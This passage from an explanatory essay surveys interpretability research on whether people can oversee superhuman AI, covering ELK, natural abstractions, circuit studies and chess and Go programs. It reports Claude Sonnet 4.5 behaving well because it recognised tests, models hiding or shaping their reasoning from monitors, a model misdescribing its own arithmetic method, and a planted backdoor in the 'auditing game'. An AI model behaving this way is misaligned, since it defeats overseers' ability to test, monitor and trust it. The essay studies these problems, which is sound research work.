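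None of this proves that ordinary training produces human simulators. Christiano and colleagues look for methods that work in the worst case, so they reject a method once they can describe one plausible way for it to fail. Working out what a person would believe also takes computation that a plain report might not need, which is a point against human simulators. Later work has looked for ways to favour the translator. In *ELK prize results*, the Alignment Research Center, which also published the diamond story, gave an honourable mention to the idea of rewarding reporters that are sensitive to what is actually happening. In its example, two worlds produce identical footage, but the diamond is safe in one and a thief has it in the other. A human simulator has to answer the same way in both. In *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*, the same organisation tries to distinguish predictions that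 the diamond will actually stay from predictions that it will only appear to.

### Do all minds find the same concepts?

A translator's task is easier if the predictor already has a concept of a diamond. According to the natural abstraction hypothesis, it probably does, because the structure of the world means that very different minds tend to form the same concepts. An abstraction here is a summary that drops most of a thing's detail and keeps what helps to predict other things.

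Wentworth (2021), in *Testing the Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*, gives the example of a gear. It consists of a vast number of moving atoms, but anyone predicting the rest of the gearbox needs only one number, the gear's angle of rotation. In a box of bouncing balls, tiny uncertainties grow with every collision until nobody can say where any ball is, while the total energy, the number of balls and the volume of the box stay the same. Any kind of mind that has to predict the box's effect on something else will therefore use these quantities.

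The hypothesis claims that small summaries of this sort exist, that they are the concepts people use, and that many kinds of mind learn them. A discussion under Wentworth's post describes an early test on networks of randomly linked variables. Each region contained 110 variables, but the information that two distant regions shared had only about three to ten dimensions. This result supports the first claim but provides little evidence about human concepts, since people have no words for the parts of a random network.

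Several commenters pointed out that people don't all share the same concepts. Traditional Polynesian navigators tracked their course by the position of a third island, sometimes an imaginary one, against the stars. Some Western anthropologists, used to maps, thought the island was an emergency refuge. Wentworth replies that minds with different needs may use different natural abstractions, just as people on a tropical island may have no concept of snow. But he claims that natural abstractions are clearly separate from one another, so two people who both have a concept of snow will mean the same thing by it.

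That reply would still leave gaps in an overseer's understanding. Some ancient cultures had no concept of zero, and one commenter suggested that people might be in a similar position relative to a superhuman AI. Olah's final fall could happen even if the natural abstraction hypothesis is true, because people may not have found all of the world's natural concepts yet. If the hypothesis is true, people are more likely to be able to learn the missing concepts, as they learned zero and as chess grandmasters have learned some concepts from AlphaZero. But the hypothesis gives less reason to expect an AI system to share ideas such as justice, which may depend on human instincts and history as much as on anything in the outside world, and these may be the ideas that overseers most need it to share.

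*Abstractions are not Natural* instead attributes any agreement between minds to similarities between the minds themselves. Current AI systems have similar designs and learn from photographs, text and code that people made. The reason their concepts match human ones hardly matters for overseeing them today, but it matters a great deal for whether the match will last. If the match comes from human data, long reinforcement learning that rewards results could erode it, whereas a match that comes from the structure of the world should survive.

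Comparisons of trained networks don't settle the issue. *Natural Abstractions* (Chan, Lang and Jenner, 2023), a review of the research, found mixed evidence. Different image networks often develop similar internal structures, and researchers can often map one network's internal activity onto another's. But some features, the patterns of activity that stand for something, appear in one network and not in another. In one study, networks developed different representations of the same small mathematical task, even with the same design and the same data in the same order. Overseers therefore can't assume that a superhuman system will share their concepts.

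### What would count as evidence

Olah's curve predicts that, beyond human level, networks will still contain clear patterns but people will be able to explain fewer of them. To test this, researchers could apply the same tools to a series of models that goes from below to above human ability in some field. For each pattern they explain, they could check whether someone who has read the explanation can predict when the pattern will appear in new cases. A falling success rate would support Olah, an early and steep fall would support Yudkowsky, and a steady rate would favour Christiano. Finding no clear patterns would be ambiguous, because the tools might be too weak.

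Olah's team had already devised a more demanding test, the "auditing game". One researcher secretly alters a network, for example to make it label any picture with both a dog and a cat as a rifle, and another tries to find the change using only interpretability tools. Yudkowsky's pessimism about interpretability would look mistaken if auditors kept finding the changes in networks more capable than themselves, even after developers had used the tools in training, while regular failures would support it. Experimenters could test Christiano's claim about checking similarly, by hiding flaws in superhuman work and measuring whether people find them with less effort than doing the work would take.

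Experiments on the diamond problem need questions whose answers are known to the experimenters but not to the people who label the training data. A direct translator would answer correctly, while a human simulator would repeat the labellers' mistake. The best evidence for the natural abstraction hypothesis would be a network that developed human concepts despite learning from data with little human influence. If only networks with similar designs and data developed the same concepts, that would support the rival explanation.

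Good results on all these tests would not refute *AGI Ruin*, which is mostly about systems far beyond human ability that may deceive people on purpose. Christiano objects that some of Yudkowsky's predictions apply only at some later stage, which makes Yudkowsky's record impossible to assess. That objection is fair, but the predictions could still be true.

### "An Alien Mind"

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, can see results that outsiders can't. His essay *An Alien Mind* (Pachocki, 2026), published in September, describes AI as "grown more than designed", the product of repeating a simple optimisation step an enormous number of times. Researchers can discover small mechanisms inside such a system, as neuroscientists do in a brain, but they can't fully describe how the whole thing works. Pachocki adds that results become harder to interpret as systems become more capable.

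This refers to the results of large training runs, which OpenAI treats as experiments, and not to Olah's final fall, though it sounds similar. Pachocki argues that it is increasingly difficult to tell how capable a system is when it surpasses people in some respects and not in others. Pachocki also warns that machine intelligence comes from a different process than human intelligence, so nobody should assume that it will follow human principles or extend them to new situations as a person would. A system could differ from people in all these ways and still use concepts they understand.

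Pachocki's account weakens Christiano's reassurance that an AI with an unfamiliar mix of abilities might remain worse than people in many important ways. Pachocki replies, in effect, that an AI needs to surpass only enough human abilities to be very useful or very dangerous. Mowshowitz (2026), in a commentary on *An Alien Mind*, adds that an AI doesn't have to be better at everything to make itself better at everything. An overseer may therefore learn little about a system's strongest areas from its familiar weaknesses.

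OpenAI has mainly checked how its models behave in new situations by reading their chains of thought, but Pachocki reports that the company can rely on this less and less. Models now mix their reasoning with messages to people and other AI systems, and developers have to supervise many of those messages, which indirectly puts pressure on the reasoning too. Models are also getting better at manipulating their own reasoning, and they can do more without writing anything down. A model could become harder to oversee in these ways even if it thought entirely in human concepts. Pachocki hopes to restore some of this oversight with monitors that have direct access to a network's internal activity, and expects confidence in monitoring to increasingly limit AI progress.

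## Networks taken apart, from small arithmetic models to large language models

Researchers take trained networks apart to test whether people can read the heuristics inside them. They started with networks so small that one explanation covers almost everything the network does. Explanations of large language models cover much less, and even an overseer with a good list of a model's heuristics may not be able to predict what the model will do with a new input.

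### Addition on a clock face

One of the best-understood networks adds numbers the way we add hours on a clock. A three-hour meeting that starts at 10 ends at 1 because the count starts again after 12, which is called addition modulo 12. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer to add modulo 113, using 30 percent of the 12,769 possible sums for training and the rest for testing. At first it only memorised the training sums. After about 10,000 passes through them, its accuracy on the unseen sums rose to nearly 100 percent.

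The researchers found that the network had learned, without being given a method, to turn each number into an angle, add the angles as rotations and convert the total back into a number. On a 12-hour clock, for example, each hour is 30 degrees, so 10 becomes 300 degrees and 3 becomes 90 degrees. They add up to 390 degrees, a full turn plus 30 degrees, so the answer is 1.

The network represents an angle by its sine and cosine, and it combines two angles with the school formulas for the sine and cosine of a sum. It then gives every possible answer c a score:

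score(c) = cos(w × (a + b − c))

Here a and b are the numbers to add, and w is the angle that stands for 1. In the clock example, the answer 1 scores cos 0°, which is 1. The answer 2 scores cos 30°, or about 0.87, and the answer 7, on the opposite side of the clock, scores −1.

On a single clock with 113 numbers, neighbouring answers would be only about 3 degrees apart and would get almost the same score. The network instead uses five clocks, on which adding 1 moves the hand 14, 35, 41, 42 or 52 places out of 113. The right answer scores 1 on every clock, for a total of 5. If the clocks all counted equally, an answer too high by 1 would total about −2.

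A formula with only these five speeds accounts for 95 percent of the variation in the network's output scores. When Nanda and colleagues removed the five speeds from the network, it did no better than guessing. When they removed all the others, it improved slightly. With this explanation, they could also see that the rotation mechanism had grown steadily before accuracy on new sums suddenly jumped. The jump came as training cleared away the memorised answers. An overseer who watched only the test results would have missed the new ability while it was forming.

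### The same sums by other methods

Similar networks can learn different methods of addition. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained two kinds of one-layer network to add modulo 59. The first, a standard transformer, used the rotation method, which they call the Clock. In the second, they fixed the attention mechanism, the part of a transformer that sets how much each token draws on the others. Without adjustable attention, the network had no easy way to multiply two inputs, which the Clock requires, and it learned a different method, which they named the Pizza.

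The Pizza algorithm also places the numbers on a circle, but it finds the midpoint of the straight line between them and works out which slice of the circle contains it. On a 12-hour clock, the midpoint between 10 and 3 lies in the direction of 15 degrees. Doubling that angle gives 30 degrees, the position of 1, which is the correct sum. The numbers 5 and 8 also add up to 1, but their midpoint lies on the other side of the centre, at 195 degrees. Doubling that gives 390 degrees, which is the same position as 30 degrees.

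The method fails when two numbers are directly opposite each other on the circle. The midpoint between 1 and 7 is the centre, as is the midpoint between 2 and 8, although the answers differ. The network compensated by using several circles with the numbers in different orders. It got 32.8 percent of sums right with one circle and 91.4 percent with three.

Small changes in a network's width or in the strength of its attention could switch it from one method to the other. Some networks ran several imperfect versions of the Pizza method at once, and others used methods that involved no circle. So an overseer can't assume that an explanation of one network will hold for a similar network trained on the same task.

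Zhong and colleagues also deliberately tested the Clock explanation on a network that used the Pizza. They isolated single circles in the network and compared its outputs with both formulas. The Pizza formula accounted for about 99 percent of the variation, but the Clock formula still accounted for about 75 percent. A researcher who knew only the Clock might have concluded from the 75 percent that it was mostly right. Explanations of large models often account for less of the variation than that.

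Later work has made this variety look more manageable. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) proposes a single, more abstract algorithm behind the different methods. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) examines networks that multiply modulo a prime number, which had seemed much harder to read because they appeared to use every clock speed at once. According to the paper, earlier researchers had analysed these networks with mathematics suited to addition. The networks convert each number into the exponent that produces it from a fixed base, then add the exponents. Modulo 7, for example, 2 is 3² and 4 is 3⁴, so their product is 3⁶, or 729, which leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 7. Multiplying 2 by 4 directly gives 8, which also leaves 1.

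A network that looks unreadable may therefore be readable with better-chosen mathematics. In this case, mathematicians had long known the right tool. If a network used a method that no mathematician had thought of, researchers would have to discover it before they could recognise it.

### Thousands of small rules

Large language models learn arithmetic as part of their general training on text. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) examined how four of them solve simple arithmetic problems in a single forward pass, concentrating on Llama 3 8B, a Meta model with about eight billion weights. To find which parts of the model mattered, they gave it a problem such as 226 − 68, replaced one part's activity with its activity from another problem, such as 21 + 17, and measured how far the answer shifted. The important parts formed a circuit, a connected subset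 of the network. On problems the full model got right, the circuit alone kept 96 percent of the model's performance.

For each of the four basic operations, about 200 neurons per layer do most of the circuit's calculation, or about 3,200 across the 16 layers that produce the answer. A neuron is one of the numbers that a layer calculates. Each neuron responds to some pattern in the problem and slightly raises the scores of certain answers. For example, one responds to subtractions whose result lies between 150 and 180. Given 226 − 68, it raises the score of the right answer, 158, but also the scores of nearby numbers. Other neurons respond to other patterns, such as an even first number. The right answer usually wins because the increases add up to the most for that answer.

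Nikankin and colleagues matched 91 percent of these neurons to rules that a person can describe. They call the collection a "bag of heuristics", something between a general method and a memorised table. To test this account, they switched off all the neurons for one rule at a time. Accuracy on the sums the rule covered fell from 95 percent by an average of 29 percentage points, and fell less on other sums. The model still got many of the affected sums right because other rules also supported the correct answer.

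The 91 percent figure is generous. A neuron qualified if a little over 60 percent of the sums that activated it matched the sums its rule picked out, so a neuron labelled "first number is even" might not activate for some even numbers. The researchers also acknowledge that they looked for patterns people would recognise. Because Llama 3 8B reads any number up to 1,000 as one token, it can't easily add digit by digit as a schoolchild does. A model that splits numbers into digits might have learned a method closer to the schoolchild's.

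Knowing which rules the model uses is not enough to tell which sums it will get wrong. Nikankin and colleagues suspected that it failed on sums that too few rules covered. But when they compared 50 sums it got right with 50 it got wrong, they found that on average more of the important neurons applied to the sums it got wrong. The difference was that, on those sums, the neurons together gave slightly less support to the correct answer.

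This is a serious difficulty for the first ground of the objection, that people can learn to recognise a bounded system's heuristics. People can recognise these heuristics one at a time, but to predict the answer to a new sum, an overseer would also have to know how strongly each of thousands of neurons responds and how much it adds to each possible answer. A computer can calculate this, but that amounts to running part of the model. A shorter summary loses accuracy when two answers have nearly equal support, which is when the model is most likely to go wrong. An overseer would predict the model's answer better by ignoring the heuristics and working out the sum, because the model is usually right. The overseer is then like Yudkowsky's chess player, who can forecast the result but not how the machine gets there.

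### Accurate orbits without Newton's law

Kepler could predict a planet's position from the shape of its orbit, but only Newton's laws explained the orbit and applied to other problems. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) asked whether a network that learns to predict orbits also learns the laws that explain them. They trained a transformer with 109 million weights on the coordinates of planets in ten million simulated solar systems. Its predictions for new systems were almost perfect, with an R² above 0.9999, where 1 means no error.

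Vafa and colleagues then trained the network further to predict the gravitational force on each planet. Newton's law makes this force proportional to the product of the two masses divided by the square of the distance between them, so a network that already used the law should have needed few examples. Its predictions were poor. Software that searches for a formula to fit a set of numbers found a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems. In one, the force was proportional to cos(cos(2.19 × m₁)), where m₁ is one of the masses, and did not depend on the distance between the planet and its sun. A comparison model that received the true masses, positions and velocities recovered Newton's law every time.

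An overseer who saw the near-perfect orbits and assumed that the network had learned Newtonian physics would therefore have been badly wrong about how it would do on a new task. But the experiment is weaker evidence about what the network does when it predicts orbits. The simulations left out the planets' pull on one another, so the network could solve the training task with Kepler's geometry, without learning about forces. The strange formulas describe its errors on the new task and may not correspond to anything inside it. Vafa and colleagues claim only that such networks behave as if they had separate heuristics for separate tasks.

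The shortcut was easier to identify in another experiment, on the board game Othello. The researchers trained several kinds of network on lists of moves from 20 million games, and the networks learned to suggest legal moves nearly always. When further trained to reconstruct the board, the networks often put pieces in the wrong places, but the wrong board frequently allowed the same moves as the right one. The networks seem to track just enough of the position to tell which moves are legal. People can state this heuristic in a sentence and use it to predict what kind of mistake a network will make. Not every heuristic helps an overseer in this way, and near-perfect performance on the original task doesn't show whether a network has learned one that does.

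### Breaking activity into features

Small arithmetic models were comparatively easy to explain because researchers knew which patterns to look for. A language model also handles law, medicine and jokes, and nobody has a list of the concepts it uses. Researchers first hoped that each neuron would stand for one concept, but many neurons seemed to respond to several unrelated things. One neuron in the image network InceptionV1, for example, responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars.

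The usual explanation was superposition, in which a network uses combinations of neurons to represent more concepts than it has neurons. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques*, a blogger's guide to the field, gives a toy example in which neurons 1 and 2 firing together mean "cat", neurons 1 and 3 mean "chair", and neurons 2 and 3 mean "bread". A researcher looking only at neuron 1 would see it fire for both cats and chairs. The number of possible pairs grows quickly, reaching 499,500 with 1,000 neurons.

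A sparse autoencoder is a second, simpler network that tries to undo the mixing. It takes the model's internal activity x at some point and rewrites it as

x ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …

Each d is a fixed pattern of activity, and each f is the strength of that pattern in the current text. Training penalises the autoencoder for reproducing x inaccurately and for using many patterns at once. The autoencoder therefore learns a large dictionary of patterns, called features, only a few of which are active at any time. Researchers then collect passages that strongly activate a feature and use them to label it. In 2023 researchers applied the method to a very small language model with 512 neurons and found features that seemed to have clear meanings, including one for God. Many people in the field hoped that larger autoencoders would find similarly clear features in the largest models.

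### Tracing how Claude adds 36 and 59

A dictionary of features lists what a model represents but not how it gets from a question to an answer. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues describe a method for following those steps. They train a replacement for part of the model, built from features similar to those of a sparse autoencoder, then trace which features activate which others as the replacement processes a particular prompt. The resulting graph leads from the words of the prompt to the first word of the answer.

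The companion paper, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025), applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic, using 30 million features. When the model was asked to name the capital of the state containing Dallas, features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for "capital" to produce "Austin". The researchers checked this in the original model by suppressing the Texas features and adding California features, and the model answered "Sacramento". The graph also contained a direct connection from Dallas to Austin, so the model was using a shortcut alongside the two-step route.

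For 36 + 59, the graph divided into two main paths. Along one path, features for "roughly 36" and "roughly 60" activated a feature for "roughly 92". Along the other, a feature that responds to adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9 activated a feature for "ends in 5". The two paths combined to produce 95, the number close to 92 that ends in 5. But when the researchers asked the model how it got its answer, it described the schoolbook method of adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens.

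Lindsey and colleagues attribute the mismatch to the model having learned the two skills separately. It learned to describe addition from people's explanations in its training text, but it learned to add through whatever weight adjustments improved its predictions. The second ground of the objection relies on models inheriting human strategies from human text. Here the model inherited the human description without the full strategy. It did share one step with people, though, since it had memorised the addition table for single digits.

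The feature for adding a 6 to a 9 is also good evidence for reuse. It was active in tables of astronomical measurements, in columns of business costs and in academic references. In one reference, the model had to predict the year of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The volumes count up from 1959, so the answer is 1959 + 36 = 1995. When the researchers swapped the feature for one that adds a 9 to a 9, the prediction changed to 1998. A person who understands the feature can therefore predict something about the model's behaviour in texts that don't look like arithmetic. How the model recognises that such a text calls for addition remains unexplained.

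Tracing sometimes reveals a model's plan before the model carries it out. When Claude 3.5 Haiku had to rhyme with "grab it", features for "rabbit" and "habit" became active before it wrote the first word of the next line. Suppressing the "rabbit" feature made it write a different line that ended in "habit". For this one line, an overseer could have predicted the ending and seen how the model was working towards it. The researchers found features for planned words in about half of the poems they examined. In the other half, the model may not have planned, or the method may have missed the plan.

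Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the published examples come from these successes. Even for those examples, the graphs capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. The replacement reproduces the model's activity imperfectly, and the method takes the model's attention patterns as given. Each graph covers a single prompt, and a trained researcher needs an hour or two to understand it clearly. Lindsey and colleagues describe the "massive complexity" behind even simple answers as their most consistent finding.

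The figure of a quarter of prompts isn't comparable with the 96 percent for Llama's arithmetic, which measured how well a set of parts works alone on one narrow task. Both figures still limit what an overseer can conclude. Lindsey and colleagues think that if their method found nothing wrong with a model, that would be only weak evidence that the model was safe, because the method could easily have missed the part that mattered.

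Claude 3.5 Haiku used the same internal features for different languages more often than a smaller, less capable model did. This fits the rising part of Olah's curve, where better models have clearer concepts, but both models were far short of the point where Olah expects legibility to fall.

### Why confidence in sparse autoencoders fell

By 2025, many researchers had stopped believing that sparse autoencoders could fully explain a model. Astral Codex Ten lists several disappointments. Different teams found different sets of features in the same model. Labels that had seemed precise turned out to be loose. A feature labeled "God," for example, might also respond to vaguely religious or awe-inspiring text, or to text with no obvious connection to God. On practical tasks such as detecting lies, simpler methods usually worked at least as well.

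Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025) comes from a team that worked on autoencoders for much of 2024. The team had measured progress by how accurately an autoencoder reproduced a model's activity with a given number of features. The scores improved, but nobody could say how low the error had to be before the features were reliable. Common summary scores also poorly distinguish features that a model has learned from ones that appear even in a network with random weights.

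The team learned more when it tested autoencoders on practical tasks. It had predicted that a detector built from a few readable features would handle unfamiliar data better than an ordinary detector, but this proved mostly false. Attempts to use the features to remove knowledge from a model also went badly. Autoencoders were still useful for finding things that nobody had thought to look for, such as signals inside a model that mark whether it can recall facts about a person. The team reduced its work on autoencoders but did not abandon it. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) describes early experiments with a new version that averages a model's activity over a whole turn of a conversation.

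### The turn to practical tasks

Google DeepMind's team also gave up complete reverse engineering as its main goal. Neel Nanda, the first author of the modular-addition paper, explained the change in a talk, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*. The team's post gives several reasons why a complete explanation still looks far off. Models now write long chains of thought and use outside tools, so producing an answer involves much more than one forward pass. When researchers disable one part of a network, other parts often compensate, which hides what the disabled part was doing. The errors of sparse autoencoders also show no sign of disappearing.

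The team's main example of the new approach is work by Jack Lindsey's group at Anthropic. Before releasing Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic tested it for misbehaviour and found none, but the model had become good at recognising tests and was choosing the most ethical action in order to pass. To find out what it would do when it didn't recognise a test, Lindsey's group compared its internal activity on a pair of contrasting prompts, took the difference as a rough direction for "this is a test", and subtracted that direction as the model ran. The rate of misbehaviour rose from 0 to about 8 percent.

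The intervention did not require a detailed explanation of how the model recognised tests. Despite years of work on them, sparse autoencoders did not produce a better direction than the single pair of prompts. But changing a model's activity can have side effects, and Google DeepMind notes that the hard part is confirming that a change in behaviour comes from removing the model's awareness of the test. Some of the 8 percent could in principle be misbehaviour that the intervention caused.

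In the Alignment Forum discussion of *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, one commenter objected to the change of direction, arguing that major discoveries usually come from open-ended curiosity and that Newton and Darwin could not have planned theirs by asking what would be useful within ten years. Others replied that most progress comes in small steps, which can reduce risk substantially. Google DeepMind calls reverse engineering one bet among several and wants researchers to judge it by whether it helps with real tasks. The company doesn't claim that complete explanation is impossible.

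### Detecting a property and explaining a strategy

Practical work often relies on probes, which test for a known property in a model's internal activity. The simplest kind is a linear probe. In Astral Codex Ten's example, a model has three neurons, whose average activity on text about cats is (0.8, 0, 0.35). To check a new text, an overseer can multiply each neuron's activity by its average for cat text and add the results. Activity of (0.7, 0.1, 0.3) gives 0.56 + 0 + 0.105, or about 0.67, which suggests the text is about cats. Activity of (0.1, 0.9, 0) gives only 0.08. Researchers actually use thousands of neurons and also collect examples without cats, so that the probe learns to distinguish text about cats from other text.

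Probes need little enough computation to run while a model is working, and they are becoming part of a wider set of tools for examining new models. The list of techniques in Astral Codex Ten's guide comes indirectly from the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, in which Anthropic reported its tests of that 2026 model. The monitors Pachocki hopes for at OpenAI would have to do this kind of detection reliably.

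A probe can show where an answer appears in a model's internal activity, but not how the model reached it. Nikankin and colleagues trained probes to read the answer to a sum from Llama's internal activity, and the probes were accurate from layer 16 onwards. To find out how Llama had calculated the answer, the researchers still had to study thousands of neurons. Vafa and colleagues add that a probe can find information in a network's activity without showing that the network uses it.

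A probe also detects only what it learned from its training examples. Google DeepMind warns that a lie detector might score perfectly on a test by catching models that openly tell themselves they are lying, yet miss a model that deceives strategically. As with the diamond in the vault, people can label only the cases they understand, so a probe might learn to recognise only the kinds of deception people can spot.

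Detection has one advantage over explanation when a system is more capable than its overseers. A probe for deception could flag a plan that nobody understands, provided that deception looks the same inside the model in simple and difficult cases. The overseer would then know that something was wrong, but not what the plan was or how to stop it. Explaining the plan would be more difficult, and researchers have managed such explanations mainly where they already knew the task well enough to recognise the method. Chess networks are a harder test because they play better than people.

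### A new case for readable neurons

In October 2026, Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire argued that the field had given up too early. *I Can See Everything* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes and assesses his argument. Cammarata examined neurons directly, without a sparse autoencoder, in Qwen3-32B, an openly available language model with about 32 billion weights. Goodfire estimates that about 90 percent of what it calls neuron poles have one main job, sometimes with smaller related ones, and another 7 percent have two related jobs. It does not yet understand the remaining 2 to 4 percent. Cammarata reports similar results for much larger models.

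On this account, researchers had mistaken related meanings for unrelated ones. Cammarata looked again at the neuron for cats and cars and concluded that it detects a V shape, which both kinds of image contain. A neuron in a language model first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and later also "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Another responded to words beginning with "pr", some strings of code and some Bengali text. The code contained "pr" words when decoded, and so did the Bengali when translated.

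If the estimates are right, they are encouraging about the legibility of concepts in large models. Cammarata says that bigger models have narrower neurons that are easier to recognise, whereas an early decline in legibility would make them harder to recognise. One neuron responds to the feeling of being proved right when a bargain works better than the expensive alternative, a concept any reader understands even though English has no single word for it.

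Some OpenAI employees called the work a historic breakthrough, while many interpretability researchers considered it solid but less dramatic. Mowshowitz points out that the 90 percent can't be compared directly with an earlier figure of 1.7 percent, though some enthusiasts had done so. He doesn't expect the work to solve interpretability soon. In Hyperdimensional's *The Beauty of Something Grown*, Dean Ball of OpenAI warns that Cammarata may be wrong, or may be right about the neurons but wrong about the implications. Ball also recalls Olah's remark that much of a neural network might be "effectively unobservable dark matter".

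In the study of Llama's arithmetic, Nikankin and colleagues labelled 91 percent of the important neurons for each kind of sum, but the labels weren't enough to predict which sums the model would get wrong. Cammarata expects understanding a network to get easier as researchers work out more of its neurons, because each one they understand narrows down what its neighbours could be doing. A fair test would be to give people the labels and connections for part of a model and ask them to predict its behaviour on new inputs without running it.

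## Board games, proofs and designs in which AI already exceeds people

Chess and Go programs have outplayed every human for years, and in 2026 AI systems began to prove theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades. In these fields, people can directly test how well they still understand work that is better than their own.

### Human concepts in a program that never saw a human game

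AlphaZero learned chess only by playing against itself, without human examples. In *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath and colleagues (2021) tested whether it had still learned concepts that human players use, such as material balance and king safety. They used simple probes to try to calculate each concept from the network's internal activity, and repeated this at successive points in training to see when each one appeared.

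The probes recovered many of the concepts accurately from the fully trained network. Many became recoverable at about the same time in training, while AlphaZero was also rapidly learning how to open a game.

The result supports the natural abstraction hypothesis, but chess is an easy case because its rules make material and king safety useful to anyone who wants to win. The probes also tested only for concepts that people already had, so the study doesn't show how much of AlphaZero's knowledge those concepts cover. The knowledge they don't cover may include what makes AlphaZero better than people at chess.

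### What four grandmasters learned from AlphaZero

In *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut and colleagues (2023) looked for knowledge in AlphaZero that people lack. They compared the network's internal activity on positions from AlphaZero's games and from human games, and found features that appeared only in the first. To search for new concepts without naming them in advance, they used AlphaZero's training history to pick out complex positions, then looked for patterns of activity that separated AlphaZero's preferred line of play from worse ones.

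A pattern of activity is no use to a chess player, so for each pattern the researchers collected positions in which it was strong, as examples a person could study. To exclude patterns that could not be taught, they first checked whether a weaker version of the network improved after training on the examples.

Four of the world's top grandmasters then attempted puzzles based on the concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and attempted new puzzles based on the same concepts. Nobody explained the concepts to them verbally, because there were no words for them. All four did better on the new puzzles than on the first set.

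Olah expected superhuman networks to have precise concepts that people lack, and this experiment suggests that people can learn some of them. It can't show what share, because the researchers had already discarded any concept the weaker network failed to learn, so the grandmasters never saw the ones too strange to teach. Four people are also too few to separate the effect of the concepts from that of practice. The score measured agreement with AlphaZero's moves, and a player can choose the same move for a different reason. Schut and colleagues add that they found only some of the possible concepts and that a single plan may combine several.

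They also noticed that AlphaZero evaluates a position on the assumption that both sides will play as well as possible, while a person has to think about the clock and a human opponent. A grandmaster may therefore understand AlphaZero's move and still not want to play it. The effort required is the more serious problem for oversight, because absorbing a few ideas about one board game took some of the best players alive, working from examples that researchers had specially prepared.

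### Looking ahead in a single pass

Leela Chess Zero (Leela) is an openly available program built on AlphaZero's design. It normally combines a neural network with a search through possible moves, and people can inspect the search. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner and colleagues (2024) studied the network alone, which picks a move in one forward pass, to find out whether it recognises good moves from patterns in the current position or computes what will happen next.

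They chose tactical puzzles that have one best line and are hard to judge without considering later moves. They replaced the network's activity on one square with its activity from a slightly altered position, and measured how far the odds of the correct first move fell. Replacing the activity on squares where later moves in the solution would land had an unusually large effect. They also found parts of the network that carry information from the squares of later moves to those of earlier ones. In positions where Leela found the best line, a simple probe of the network's activity predicted its move two turns ahead with 92 percent accuracy.

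An overseer with such a probe could sometimes predict a system's strategy before its first move, much as the "rabbit" feature revealed how Claude's rhyme would end. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) found that the network can process positions up to seven moves ahead and considers more than one line of play, although this varies greatly from position to position. Jenner and colleagues note that they can't describe exactly how the look-ahead works, that they deliberately chose positions that call for it, and that chess may reward it more than most tasks do.

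Finding the look-ahead isn't enough to predict the network's move, either. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) examines puzzles for which Leela's middle layers find the solution and its later layers drop it. The paper repeats the tests of Jenner and colleagues on these puzzles and concludes that the look-ahead can work normally and still be overridden by biases learned in training, such as a general bias toward safe moves. An overseer who had correctly identified the look-ahead and read the winning move from a middle layer would have wrongly predicted that the network would play it. As with Llama's arithmetic, the overseer would also need to know how the network's mechanisms are weighted against each other.

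### How many of a program's moves a strong player finds

Vinge's Principle rules out predicting every move of a stronger player, but we can estimate how many a person might get right from figures in *Intrinsic Chess Ratings*. Regan and Haworth (2011) compared tournament players' moves with the first choices of the chess program Rybka 3, leaving out the first eight turns of each game and positions in which one side was more than three pawns ahead. In games from 2006 to 2009, players rated about 2700, a level only a few dozen people had reached, chose the program's move 56.3 percent of the time.

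Over 40 moves, such a player can expect to match the program about 22 or 23 times:

40 × 0.563 ≈ 22.5

If each match is independent of the others, the chance of matching all 40 is

0.563⁴⁰ ≈ 0.0000000001

or about one in 10 billion. So the player can foresee more than half of the moves and has practically no chance of foreseeing the whole game.

Almost all of the difference in strength between the best players in the sample and weaker ones lies in a few moves. Players rated 1600, an ordinary club standard, matched the program 42.9 percent of the time, or on about 17 moves in 40. The best players matched only about five more moves per game, yet the standard rating formula implies that a 1600 player would score about one point in 560 games against a 2700 player.

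Regan and Haworth's account of how people choose moves helps explain this. When one move is clearly best, a player will probably find it. When five moves are about equally good, each has about a 20 percent chance of being chosen, and a player who picks a different one from the program loses nothing. Many of the 17 or 18 misses are therefore harmless. The harmful ones occur where a good move looks ordinary until someone calculates far ahead, and the researchers expect weaker players to overlook those moves more often.

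Those are also the moves that an overseer would most want to predict. A high average success rate gives little assurance if the failures are concentrated where the system outperforms the overseer. Someone who predicts 95 percent of a system's actions has only about a 13 percent chance of getting 40 in a row right. They will miss two of the 40 on average, and those may be the ones that matter.

The figure of one in 10 billion is only a rough guide. Regan and Haworth's model treats moves as independent, but they point out that real moves often belong to a plan, and a player who shares the program's plan will match it several times in a row. The players were also trying to win, and someone trying to guess the program's moves might match more of them. But at the search depth they used, Rybka 3 had a rating of about 2650 to 2700, no better than the strongest people in the sample. A modern program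 would probably find more moves that a person would not.

### A blind spot in superhuman Go programs

Go programs turned out to have a serious, unforeseen weakness. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained an attacking program solely to beat KataGo, one of the strongest Go programs. The attacker won more than 97 percent of its games, even when KataGo had enough computing time to play at a superhuman level. It won by setting a trap, not by playing Go well. Players capture stones in Go by surrounding them, and the attacker lured KataGo into building a ring of stones around a small enemy group, then surrounded the ring. KataGo failed to detect the danger until it was too late to save the ring.

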